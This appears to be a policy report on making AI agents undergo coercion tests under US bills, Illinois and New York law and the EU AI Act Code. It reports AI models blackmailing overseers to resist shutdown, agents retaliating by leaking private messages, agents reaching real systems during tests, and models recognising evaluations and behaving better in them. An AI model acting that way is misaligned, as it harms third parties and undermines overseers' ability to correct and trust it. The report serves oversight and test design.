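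An Illinois auditor therefore probably can't insist on a coercion test the developer never promised, but can still draw attention to the missing test. Wilson Sonsini notes that developers must publish a redacted copy of the report and send it to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General. The Attorney General can then seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

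Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that the Illinois law encourages, but does not require, developers to make disclosures "consistent with, or superior to, industry best practices". Anthropic has published blackmail results since 2025, so best practice now arguably includes publishing them. If legislators made this standard mandatory, an auditor would have a much stronger argument for asking to see such results.

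### The FRONTIER Act as introduced in July

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action since the House referred it to committee that day. If Congress doesn't pass the bill by early January, when the current session ends, a member will have to reintroduce it.

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines catastrophic risk almost exactly as California does. It names extortion, applies the same thresholds and requires the harm to arise from a single incident. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the single-incident condition was absent from the Great American AI Act, a longer draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. The July wording therefore excludes harm that adds up across thousands of separate extortions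 by agents built on one model, which the June wording might have covered.

The July bill is more useful than the state laws in other ways. It creates an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who must issue regulations "establishing minimum requirements for frontier AI frameworks" within 180 days. The Under Secretary could therefore decide part of what a framework contains, whereas New York's office can only implement an Act that leaves the content largely to the developer. A rule could require every framework to include a test for unprompted extortion. Large developers would then have to publish that commitment and keep it, or face a penalty of up to $1 million for each day of violation.

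A developer could object that the bill's framework requirements refer to whether a model has "a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk", while making threats unprompted is a propensity rather than a capability. But the regulations must address the bill's listed requirements "at a minimum", so they can go further. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk also concerns what a model does without human oversight, which a capability test alone can't show.

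The July bill's incident rules are also broader than those of California and New York, because they list "loss of control of such model" without requiring that anyone be hurt. If an office manager told Larkfield that its agent had blackmailed her into leaving it running, Larkfield might have to report this within 72 hours, even if nobody was injured and little money was lost. Because the bill doesn't define the phrase, Larkfield could argue that it means Larkfield's own loss of control, not a customer's.

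### What a licensed verifier could demand

The July bill would subject the biggest companies to something much closer to an independent judgement than the Illinois audit. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would have to hire an independent verification organisation, which is a private assessor with a federal licence. A smaller developer that had earned at least $50 million and spent $1 billion would need only a yearly audit of whether it had followed its own framework.

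If a company's framework never mentioned extortion and so required no test for it, the auditor could still find that the company had complied with the framework. The verifier would have to assess whether the framework was adequate, and could report the omission as a deficiency. The verifier would make this assessment at least every six months, for models the company uses internally as well as those it sells.

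Under the bill, the Under Secretary of Commerce must set minimum requirements for assessments. An organisation that wants a licence as a verifier must submit a plan of the benchmarks and methods it will use, and the Under Secretary can grant the licence only if every element of the plan is adequate. The Under Secretary could therefore refuse to license any verifier whose plan had no way to detect coercion.

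Verifiers would have a reason to look for neglected risks, because one that approved a model with inadequate safeguards could lose its licence, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer failed to adopt. But the developer chooses its verifier and might prefer one that requires less. The bill includes rules on conflicts of interest and funding intended to prevent this.

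If a verifier recommended that a very large developer test its email agent for blackmail and the developer refused, the bill would not directly punish the refusal, although the regulations could make some corrective action compulsory. The developer would have to explain its response to the verifier within 14 days. The verifier would then give a signed opinion on whether the response was adequate, and the developer would have to include that opinion in a report to the Under Secretary. The verifier could also run the test itself. The developer would have to give it access to personnel, systems and any other information reasonably necessary for the assessment, and would risk a penalty for each day it refused access.

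The Under Secretary could require an extra assessment at any time, for instance after a critical safety incident, which is close to a power to order a coercion test of one company's models. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, though a few blackmail emails in a simulated office would be very unlikely to justify suspension. The Secretary would have to state what the company must do to have the order lifted, and this could include passing a coercion test.

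The standard that verifiers apply might give too little weight to a bad result. The bill calls mitigation acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. For example, an email agent might save its users $3 billion a year, while a verifier estimates a one-in-1,000 chance each year that the agent will blackmail someone into leaving a dangerous system running, causing $10 billion in losses. The average loss is $10 million a year, far less than the benefit, so the agent would pass. The verifier could reach this conclusion without asking whether a cheap change in training would have removed the risk or counting any victims of the agent's smaller harms.

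If the bill had become law on 1 January 2027, the rules for verifiers would have been due at the end of June. Very large developers would then have had a year to hire a verifier, starting when the first suitable licence was issued, so some might not have had one until the middle of 2028.

### The revised FRONTIER Act and its rivals

Trahan published a revised plan on 19 November. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says the plan adds a category of catastrophic risk for recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds more capable AI. Public accounts don't mention a change to the part about extortion. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported a week later that Trahan had released a section-by-section summary but no bill text, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

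Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a draft of the SAFE AI Act from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy appeared at the start of December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them with the revised FRONTIER Act. All three bills would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ on who would do the testing.

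| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Who evaluates models | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Bill in committee | Licensed private verifiers for the largest developers; auditors check that others follow their frameworks | Blocks some new duties on developers |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Summary published on 19 November | Licensed private verifiers | Stronger state laws survive |
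| MONITOR Act | Bill | Independent verification organisations | Stronger state laws survive |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Stronger state laws survive |

Hashim and colleagues call the revised FRONTIER Act the least prescriptive of the three because it sets no binding federal safety standards. The lack of standards wouldn't necessarily rule out a mandatory coercion test, since a regulator can require a test without setting a passing score. A company could then publish results showing a high rate of blackmail and still release the model, unless the government thought the model was dangerous enough to block.

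The MONITOR Act would require a company to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The regulator wouldn't need an explicit power to order each test, because it could withhold approval until it had seen the evidence it wanted. The evidence it could ask for would depend on the risks it may lawfully consider. It could ask for results from blackmail tests in every application if those risks included extortion or threats used to resist shutdown, but a developer could reasonably refuse to provide them if the risks were limited to weapons and cyberattacks.

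Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would test models before companies used them internally or released them, and models would have to meet government standards. The evaluators could run a coercion test in office scenarios the developer had never seen, which could reveal threats that the developer would not report because it had never looked for them. The draft would also let the Commerce Department's AI testing centre require companies to maintain specified levels of human oversight. A model that blackmails its overseers weakens that oversight, so the centre would have another reason to test for threats.

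The draft's liability rules might do even more for people harmed on a small scale, because they would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. One example is the agent that loses a refund dispute and sends the customer's private messages to his employer. The customer is a third party and the developer presumably didn't intend the leak, so the rules could apply even though the leak is neither extortion nor anywhere near a catastrophe. Bob, whose shop suffers when Alice's agent carries out a threat against his agent, might also have a claim. The liability rules wouldn't require tests, but a developer that has to pay for its agents' retaliation has good reason to find out how often they retaliate.

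The SAFE AI Act would take the longest to help, because most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay its biggest problem. It is the only one of the three current proposals with support from both parties, though Maloy is its only Republican backer. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

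### Narrower federal proposals

Some other federal proposals would not cover coercion. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to their models before release. The agency would look for capabilities that help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. A model could pass this review even if it resorted to blackmail in every simulated workplace test.

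Anthropic has also shared a draft bill with members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a court could block a model only over a catastrophic risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Extortion is not among these grounds, although Anthropic created the best-known blackmail test. The third ground also doesn't cover a company that loses control of an agent it uses, because it refers only to the developer's control. Covered developers would have to test for serious risks and submit to regular outside evaluation, so evaluators might still examine whether a model would use blackmail to avoid being shut down, as a step towards escape.

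The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, has more promising wording. It would direct the Department of Homeland Security to make companies remain able to stop or shut down their systems. The department's rules could say that a working off switch isn't enough if the agent can frighten the person responsible for using the switch. Those rules would be due 90 days after the bill became law, much sooner than most of the SAFE AI Act's measures. Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before the current session ends. However, the bill would not cover systems that a developer uses only internally, and its definition of an incident excludes anything that happens during structured testing.

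### What would happen to the state laws

A federal law could override any requirements New York or Illinois imposed. Section 9 of the July FRONTIER Act would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting, or disclosure of how they manage catastrophic risk. The bill doesn't define "new". The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, takes it to mean that FRONTIER would override new state laws on these subjects. Trahan's office went further in September, telling Saxena (2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*) that the bill would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

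On either reading, New York's office would have trouble introducing a reporting form that asked about extortion, because the form would require developers to disclose how they test for a catastrophic risk. Yet the July text might have left states free to impose a stronger duty. A law requiring developers to run their own coercion tests, but not to publish the results or show them to an outsider, doesn't fit any of the three areas. A developer would point to another passage, which protects state rules on the use of AI only if they impose no substantive obligations on developers over "model development, training, evaluation, or release". But that passage describes what states may still do, and the ban is narrower.

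States would also have kept their general laws. A prosecutor could still have charged someone who used an AI agent to extort money, and an Attorney General could have sued a developer under a consumer-protection law that applies to every business.

The dispute over whether federal law should override state law has become less urgent. The proposal in Trahan's November summary would override weaker state laws and leave more protective ones in place, "to create a federal floor", and Hashim and colleagues report that none of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws. New York could therefore add questions about extortion to its forms even after Congress acted. In Illinois, according to Wilson Sonsini, developers may follow a federal standard instead of the state's only if it matches the state's duties on risk assessment and independent audits. Anthropic's draft bill, by contrast,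 would override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

### Voluntary vetting

Until Congress acts, federal testing depends mainly on agreements with the companies. In Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, Trump told agencies to develop a framework under which developers can give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. MeriTalk reports that the order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing or clearance of new models.

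Thirty days would be plenty for a basic coercion test. But the order doesn't require companies to offer access, and it doesn't authorise the government to delay a release if the model makes threats. In practice, companies may feel less free than the order's terms suggest. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

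In September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, along with Elon Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, signed an accord with Trump on AI regulation. The accord is voluntary and provides for internal and external auditors to assess safety, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The White House has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire their external auditors. A company that wanted an outside opinion on whether its agents make threats could put the question in the auditor's contract without waiting for New York, Illinois or Congress to act.

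## What a required test would have to specify, and the case against requiring one

An auditor checking whether a company's AI agents make threats would first have to decide what counts as a threat, where to look for threats, and how many are too many. None of the laws or bills specifies these things. A regulator that required every developer to run a coercion test would have to specify all three precisely enough to determine whether a developer had passed or failed.

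### Which behaviours count

The test should score each of the four behaviours separately, because a definition written for one can miss another. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a study of what happens when training rewards a model for misbehaving, includes instructions for an AI judge that looks for blackmail. The judge must count even subtle conditional threats, but not a message that tells an employee's boss about the employee's private affairs to get the employee fired, because the agent attaches no condition. That is a sensible definition of blackmail, but an agent that retaliated this way in every run would score zero.

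Scorers also have to look at what agents do, not just what they write. Smith and colleagues gave agents tools that could punish the other side and told them to coerce. In the settings where agents sought an overseer's approval, they used the tools to punish the other side in 65% of conversations and stated a conditional threat in 54%.

Some threats are too weak to work. Oesterheld and colleagues gave their agents examples of threats to ignore. In one, someone demands $10 billion from a person with an average income and threatens to burn down their home. In another, a protester tells a manufacturer to drop a product or he will stop watering his own houseplants. The arson threat should count in a coercion test even though the victim can't pay, because it shows what the agent is willing to threaten. The houseplant threat shouldn't count, because the manufacturer would be no worse off if the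 protester carried it out. A bluff should count, because its target usually can't tell that it's a bluff.

### Telling extortion from lawful pressure

Businesses often pressure one another, and an agent that never did so would be useless for collecting debts. To separate lawful pressure from extortion, a scorer can check whether the agent's owner is entitled to carry out the threatened act, whether the owner has a fair claim to what the agent demands, and whether the act and the demand are connected. The table applies these checks to the restaurant chain's buying agent, which has photographs of rats in a supplier's warehouse.

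| What the agent does | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Says the chain will buy elsewhere unless the price falls by a fifth | Lawful | The chain can choose its suppliers |
| Says the chain will sue unless the supplier refunds a spoiled delivery | Lawful | The chain has a claim to the money, and a court can decide it |
| Sends the photographs to a food inspector and asks for nothing | Lawful | There is no demand |
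| Says it will send the photographs to a newspaper unless the price falls by a fifth | Extortion | The chain has no claim to the discount |
| Writes that it would hate to see the photographs in a newspaper, then asks for a discount | Extortion | The supplier will understand the threat |
| Says it will report the rats unless the supplier refunds the spoiled delivery | Disputed | The supplier may owe the money, but the agent is selling its silence |

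States differ on whether someone may threaten to report a crime to make the offender put it right. New York gives a defence if the person reasonably believes the crime happened and has no other purpose. California is stricter. In *Flatley v. Mauro* (2006), its Supreme Court held that a lawyer's demand letter was extortion because it combined a demand for money with threats to accuse the target of crimes, some of them unrelated to the client's claim. A standard meant for several jurisdictions should therefore count these disputed messages separately.

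The EU's Code (Samwald et al.) makes a similar distinction for people. It protects outside evaluators from retaliation by the companies whose models they test, but not if the evaluators use their findings to threaten anyone. Publishing the findings on a timetable agreed in advance doesn't count as coercion. By the same logic, a billing agent that warns a customer it will close her account on the date in her contract isn't threatening her.

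Even a plain report to the inspector could be retaliation if the agent sends it only because it has lost an argument with the supplier. Testers can check for this by running the same scenario with and without the argument. They should also include cases in which firm, lawful pressure is the right response, because otherwise a model could pass by refusing to chase any debt.

### Scenarios, tools and what to test

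Each scenario has to give the agent a goal, some leverage, a way to use that leverage, and at least one legitimate way to reach the goal. Without one, the test would repeat the fault that critics found in the 2025 blackmail experiments. The tools should be as realistic as the Code requires but should not reach anyone outside the test.

A blackmail test that gave the model a live email account could frighten a real person. In the British AI Security Institute's cybersecurity tests, an agent sent malicious files to real people, according to Human Resources Director's *AI agent sent malicious files to real people during safety test* (2026). The agents had internet access, but the institute had no purpose-built system for monitoring the tests in real time, as Scientific American reported. Telling the model that everything is simulated is not a safeguard. *From chatbots to hackers* (Sharma, 2026)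 describes Claude models that broke into the live systems of three organisations after Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation.

A regulator must also decide whether developers should test the model, the finished product or several agents together. The Code covers models, though under one of its recitals Signatories should consider the software that other companies may build around them. Testing the model with few safeguards shows how readily it makes threats, and testing the product shows whether a filter stops them. If Larkfield, the invented email-agent company, tested only its own filtered product, it would learn little about what the model might do in a customer's product that lacks the filter.

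The result of a test for threats between AI systems depends on which opponent the tested model faces. In one of Smith and colleagues' settings, two agents negotiated a meeting time. An agent told to use coercion got its preferred time in 53.5% of runs, but 44.7% ended with no meeting, mostly when the other agent was Claude Sonnet 4.6. A standard should therefore name several opponents, including some that give in and some that refuse, since a model may make a threat only after its opponent refuses.

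Developers would also have to repeat the test after further training, even if the new training data had nothing to do with threats. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) searched for ordinary-looking data that gives models unwanted habits, such as resisting shutdown, and found 6,575 such datasets covering eight behaviours. Machine-learning researchers who read a sample of the data picked the right side effect in 63% of trials, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The search was deliberate, so it doesn't show how often developers create such habits by accident.

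### Scoring ambiguous messages

A single scoring decision can greatly change a test's result. When Smith and colleagues told two Claude models to coerce an overseer, the models almost never stated a threat. But in about a quarter of its conversations, each model used a tool that could punish the reviewing agent, almost always to record the review as blocking a software release. Smith and colleagues call this a routine step that is at most ambiguously coercive. The reported rate of coercion would be about 25% if a scorer counted this step and close to zero otherwise.

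A workable procedure would start with an AI judge that screens every run. Two people who don't know which model they are assessing would then read every run the judge flagged and decide what a reasonable recipient would take each message to mean. The standard should require developers to publish how often the two readers disagree.

The human readers matter because, in 3,000 runs, a judge that wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless runs would raise about 15 false alarms, while a model that threatens someone in 0.1% of runs would produce three real threats. The readers should also check a random sample of the runs that the judge passed, because the judge can miss threats. Anthropic used an AI agent to search about 141,000 test transcripts for cases in which its models had reached the internet. The search missed a set of transcripts that contained a further incident, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and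 Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*.

### How many runs, and what rate is too high

Larkfield tests its model 100 times and sees no threats. If the model's true rate of making threats is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^100. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3%, so Larkfield can rule out only rates above 3% with 95% confidence. For any large test that finds no threats, this limit is roughly three divided by the number of runs. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 runs without a threat, and a rate of one in a million takes about three million.

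Across a million sessions like those in the test, a threat rate of 3% would mean 30,000 threats, and 0.1% would mean 1,000. But testers choose situations that make threats tempting, and most office work isn't like that. If only one real session in 1,000 gave the agent both a motive and some leverage, a rate of 0.1% in the test would mean about one threat in a million real sessions. The real rate could also be higher than the test rate, because an agent that works in one office for months may collect more secrets and have less reason to suspect a test.

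The formula also assumes that the runs are independent samples of the situations that matter, and 3,000 runs in one fictional office reveal little about any other office. If the model makes threats in only one in 50 offices, but in most runs there, a test with 500 runs in each of six randomly chosen offices would miss the problem 89% of the time. Spreading the same 3,000 runs across 150 randomly chosen offices, with 20 runs in each, would reduce that to 5%.

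A rule that failed any model for a single threat would often fail good ones. A model with a true threat rate of 0.03%, well below a limit of 0.1%, would have a 59% chance of making at least one threat in 3,000 runs. To allow one threat and still rule out a rate of 0.1%, Larkfield would need about 4,750 runs. The standard should apply its limit to the highest rate consistent with the results, not the observed rate, so that a developer can't benefit from running a small test.

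The standard should also set out what a developer must do at each level. For biological risks, GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* recommends that developers link capability thresholds to specific responses, and a coercion standard could do the same with rates of threat-making. For example, Larkfield might have to investigate and report any confirmed threat. If it could not rule out a rate of 0.1%, it would have to keep the model away from private messages, and if it could not rule out 1%, it could not sell the model as an agent. These limits depend on how much harm people are prepared to accept, so an experiment can't determine them.

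### When the model recognises the test

These calculations are of little use if the model behaves better in the test than it would in real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) recounts two signs of this problem from 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of runs in one set of tests, and the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being evaluated rose from 20% to 80% during its training.

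Li and colleagues then gave 12 models transcripts from both tests and real use, and asked which were which. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect performance 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. All three companies have since released newer models, which may do better still. But the models were asked directly, so the scores probably overstate what they would notice unprompted.

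Researchers disagree about how much this recognition matters. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not their output mentions that they are in a test. But a model resorted to blackmail more often when researchers suppressed its recognition of the test. Both findings could be right, because a model's output may be a poor guide to what it has recognised. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that all six models studied had internal activity that distinguished test prompts from real ones. A model might also behave worse in a test if it concludes that nobody can get hurt.

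Testers therefore can't add a fixed correction to the result. Besides pass and fail, a coercion standard needs an inconclusive outcome for clean scores from models that could easily tell they were being tested. At least one outside evaluator has already declined to assess a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. Li and colleagues recommend publishing a measure of test recognition next to every safety result.

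The Code provides a basis for such a rule because it requires tests to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Its glossary gives examples of how to show each. Internal validity means the result is as accurate as possible within the test. A developer can show it with large samples, varied prompts and environments, scorers who don't know which model they are judging, and safeguards that keep test material out of training. The examples also include techniques to measure or reduce a model's ability to evade oversight, which would cover repeating the test while suppressing the model's recognition that it is being tested.

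To show external validity, Larkfield could use many different offices and document how they differ from real ones. For reproducibility, other researchers must be able to get consistent results from the same materials. But the glossary only lists ways a company "may" show these qualities, so a developer could choose the easiest. A coercion standard would need to make some of them compulsory, including a minimum number of runs and a measure of recognition.

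### Public criteria and private scenarios

Judging developers by rules they haven't seen is unfair, but a developer that knows the exact test scenarios can train its model to pass them. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training makes misalignment harder to detect and removes little of it.

A regulator could publish the definitions, scoring instructions, number of runs, limits and a few retired scenarios as examples, but keep the current scenarios private. Driving examiners similarly publish the rules of the road but not the route. If Larkfield failed, it would receive the transcripts so it could challenge the scoring, and the testers would replace the scenarios it had seen. Other researchers could still check the results, because the Code lets a developer show reproducibility by giving the AI Office its test data and code securely.

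Test scenarios are harder to keep secret when the developer runs the test itself. Signatories to the Code promise not to train on the inputs and outputs of outside evaluators' tests of released models without permission, but that promise doesn't cover scenarios a company writes for itself. A standard could require the company's testers to keep their scenarios from the staff who train the model. The testers could also put a distinctive string of characters in every test file so that anyone who later collects training data can filter the files out.

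### The case against a mandate

The most basic objection is that hardly anyone can point to a real victim of coercion by an AI model. OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) summarises a study by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience that found nearly 700 real cases of AI systems ignoring instructions, evading safeguards or deceiving people. The summary mentions deleted emails and files but not blackmail. In *Scheming in the wild* (2026), Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs of the same centre argue that laboratory tests may produce behaviour that never occurs in real settings.

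The individual stories are weak evidence too. Inc. Russia, citing TechCrunch, reports that a company's agent threatened to send an employee's compromising emails to the board after he tried to stop it doing something. The story comes from a partner at Ballistic Ventures, an investment firm that backs a company selling protection against such agents. Another agent attacked the software maintainer Scott Shambaugh online. Some observers believe a person was involved, partly because the agent later apologised, according to Financial Express' *It got rejected. Then it wrote a hit piece*. A later post on The Shamblog is titled "The Operator Came Forward".

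Victims of blackmail have good reason to keep quiet, so a small number of reports doesn't prove that cases are rare. Requiring evidence of harm before any testing would also mean that the problem is discovered only after someone has been harmed. Still, the objection is partly right. The evidence justifies measuring how often agents make threats, but it is too thin to show what rate should block a release.

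Critics could also say that a coercion test duplicates broader tests for misalignment. Kutasov and colleagues regard blackmail as a symptom of a wider failure in training and think it unwise to treat the symptom alone. But a broad test detects threats only if it gives the agent someone to threaten and something to threaten them with, and Lynch and colleagues' 2026 audit did not measure threats in its main case studies. Coercion scenarios should therefore be a compulsory part of a broader audit, which would also show whether a model that has stopped making threats has started misbehaving in other ways.

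False reassurance is a more serious danger. After Anthropic's newer models scored zero on the blackmail test, The Next Web (2026) reported that the company said it had eliminated the behaviour, which is a stronger claim than its own researchers make. Customers may not notice the difference between these claims. A regulator can reduce the danger by requiring developers to report results in terms such as "fewer than one threat in 1,000 runs of these scenarios" and forbidding them to advertise a model as free of coercion. But some customers will treat any official pass as proof of safety, however carefully the regulator words it.

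Cost is a weaker objection for the companies these laws cover. Smith and colleagues collected more than 52,000 usable transcripts for a single research project. At an assumed $5 a run, testing all four behaviours 3,000 times each would cost $60,000. Writing believable scenarios and paying people to read the results might cost several times more. A company that can train a frontier model can afford that, though it would have less to spend on testing for cyberattacks.

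Testing methods are also immature, and a rule could keep developers using outdated ones. Casper and Mindermann (2026) report in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that behaviour that undermines human control, including recognising tests, is now a major challenge to safety testing in practice. They also say that practices for managing groups of agents are still being researched. Researchers haven't even settled how to measure test recognition. Li and colleagues found that the choice of questions and transcripts can affect the results more than the differences between models do. A law that named the 2025 blackmail scenario would already be out of date. A law would be much less likely to hold back better methods if it required developers to measure unprompted threats and left the scenarios to a standard revised every year.

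Finally, test material might teach models to make threats. Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude picked up some of its bad behaviour from science fiction, and thousands of published blackmail transcripts could conceivably do the same. Ye and colleagues' findings suggest that people would struggle to predict this effect. Running a test doesn't change the model, so the danger arises only if someone later trains on the transcripts, which is another reason to keep them private and mark the files. There seems to be no direct evidence that a coercion test has made any model more threatening.

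### Softer options

A regulator could require developers only to disclose the results of any tests they run. This would cost almost nothing and leave researchers free to improve their methods, but a developer that expected a bad result could skip the test and have nothing to publish. Results would also be hard to compare unless everyone used the same format. GovAI found this problem in biological testing, where developers use different methods, baselines and reporting practices. OpenAI told ITPro that the AI community has no clear standard for reporting misalignment and that it was developing its own framework.

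A law could instead require a test only after a credible report of coercion. That would spare developers whose models cause no trouble, but it relies on victims to come forward, and many won't.

A duty to test and report without a pass mark fits the present evidence better. It would apply only to models that developers expect people to use as agents with access to private messages or the power to negotiate. Developers would have to run a minimum number of tests for each of the four behaviours, measure how well the model recognised them, and publish the results in a common format. A developer could publish an alarming rate of these behaviours and still release the model unless another law prevented it, but regulators would get the data that sceptics rightly say is missing. They could add a pass mark once researchers had shown that models that do well in the test also make fewer threats in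 actual use.

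## Which body would set the criteria

Before a coercion test can be compulsory, someone has to define its terms and set the minimum number of runs and the reporting format. At present each developer makes these choices itself, and a regulator may judge them later.

Suppose Larkfield, the invented company that sells a model for office email, runs 3,000 simulations. It finds 12 plain threats and another 40 messages that a nervous reader might take as threats. Larkfield can report a rate of 0.4% or, if it counts the doubtful messages, 1.7%. If the highest rate it accepts is 1%, the model passes only when the doubtful messages are left out. Larkfield chose both the scoring rule and the limit, and could have chosen either after seeing the results.

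Real developers make similar choices. Martino Lena cites an example from OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused during tests of whether it could do something dangerous, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model was able but unwilling. That choice was cautious, and OpenAI disclosed it. The cautious choice is harder to identify in a coercion test, because an agent that declines to pressure anyone may be well behaved or may have recognised the test.

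### The AI Office's options

The AI Office can already demand a developer's test results and evaluate a model itself. It could set criteria for every developer by issuing guidance or having the Code revised.

Guidance is quicker, and Signatories have accepted that the Code should be read in line with it. A notice on coercion could extend the European Commission's existing guidance on AI agents, which describes the Commission's thinking on agents as preliminary. That guidance already notes that providers of the most capable models must consider a model's autonomy and its use as an agent when they manage risk. The Commission's October report on who within a company is responsible for risk draws on practice in other safety-critical industries and shows how detailed such documents can be without any change to the Code.

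A revision would carry more weight because Signatories would be committing to the new text. The AI Act directs the AI Office to encourage and facilitate reviews of codes of practice. Revisers could add threats to the harmful-manipulation clause, or require companies to consider propensity when they define risk tiers. But the first Code took about nine months to draft, and a company that disliked the new version could decline to sign it. The Act as adopted in 2024 let the Commission impose common rules if it found a code inadequate, which gives companies some incentive to accept a reasonable revision.

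Martino Lena wants the next revision to include her public taxonomy of judgement calls. The AI Office would list the points in a model's lifecycle at which developers have to make such calls, and each developer would record what it decided and why. Larkfield could still leave out the 40 doubtful messages, but it would have to disclose this, and the AI Office could see whether Larkfield's competitors had done the same.

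### The contractors who write the Commission's tests

The AI Office has a small staff, but it can use contractors to help design a coercion test. In 2025 it put out a tender for technical help worth €9,080,000, according to The EU AI Act Newsletter. Five of the tender's six lots cover types of risk, including loss of control (about €1.8 million) and harmful manipulation (about €1.2 million). The sixth, worth about €1.1 million, pays for software, cloud support and methods for testing agents.

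The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, describes much the same work for each type of risk. The contractors hold workshops with the AI Office to produce a risk model, scenarios and thresholds. They build new tests that are private to the Commission, fit existing public tests into the same scheme, and write a standard procedure and reporting template. They also carry out more complex evaluations on request and brief the AI Office on new models and incidents.

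Private scenarios and a common reporting format are much of what a coercion standard needs. The notice doesn't expressly make the thresholds private, so the AI Office could publish them and keep the scenarios private. The thresholds wouldn't bind developers, but they would show what rate of threats the AI Office considers alarming.

The winners of some lots are public. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, leads the work on risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, according to its announcement, *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). Its partners in the three-year project include SecureBio and SaferAI. Technopolis Group, a consultancy that helped the AI Office prepare the first Code, is working on sociotechnical risks with the Dutch research organisation TNO and others until the end of 2028.

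The lots that matter most for coercion are those on loss of control, manipulation and agent testing. There seems to be no public announcement of who leads any of the three, and no published results. FAR.AI has announced that it will do adversarial testing as a subcontractor on the manipulation lot. The contractors are building tests that outsiders aren't supposed to see, so the lack of public information need not mean that the work is going badly.

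The division into lots could also leave gaps. Blackmail to avoid shutdown belongs under loss of control, and blackmail of a minister would fit under manipulation. An agent that leaks a customer's private messages in revenge would have to go under sociotechnical risks, if anywhere. Threats between AI systems have no obvious place, although the software for testing agents might be able to run two agents against each other. The AI Office would have to ask one of the teams to test each behaviour that was left out, which it could do under the provision for extra evaluations on request.

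### The Taskforce and the Scientific Panel

The Signatory Taskforce, where the AI Office meets the companies that have signed the Code, has no power to make rules, but it can influence how companies apply them. *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, an article in the German trade press, argues that the Taskforce's meetings show which readings of the Code are prevailing long before the first fines. The AI Office published its report of the 17 July 2026 meeting only 17 days later.

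The Taskforce would be a good place to check whether a definition of a threat works in practice. Companies that sell debt-collection agents, for instance, would soon notice if the definition counted ordinary payment reminders. But the Taskforce would be poorly suited to deciding how many threats are acceptable, because every member except the AI Office would have to meet that limit. Meta, which hasn't signed the Code, would have no say in the Taskforce.

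The Scientific Panel is better placed to give independent advice. In its call for applicants, the European Commission (2025) called for 60 members serving in a personal capacity. The Act requires them to be independent of AI providers, and their tasks include helping to develop methods for evaluating general-purpose models. A group of members could draft criteria for a coercion test and publish them with the AI Office's approval.

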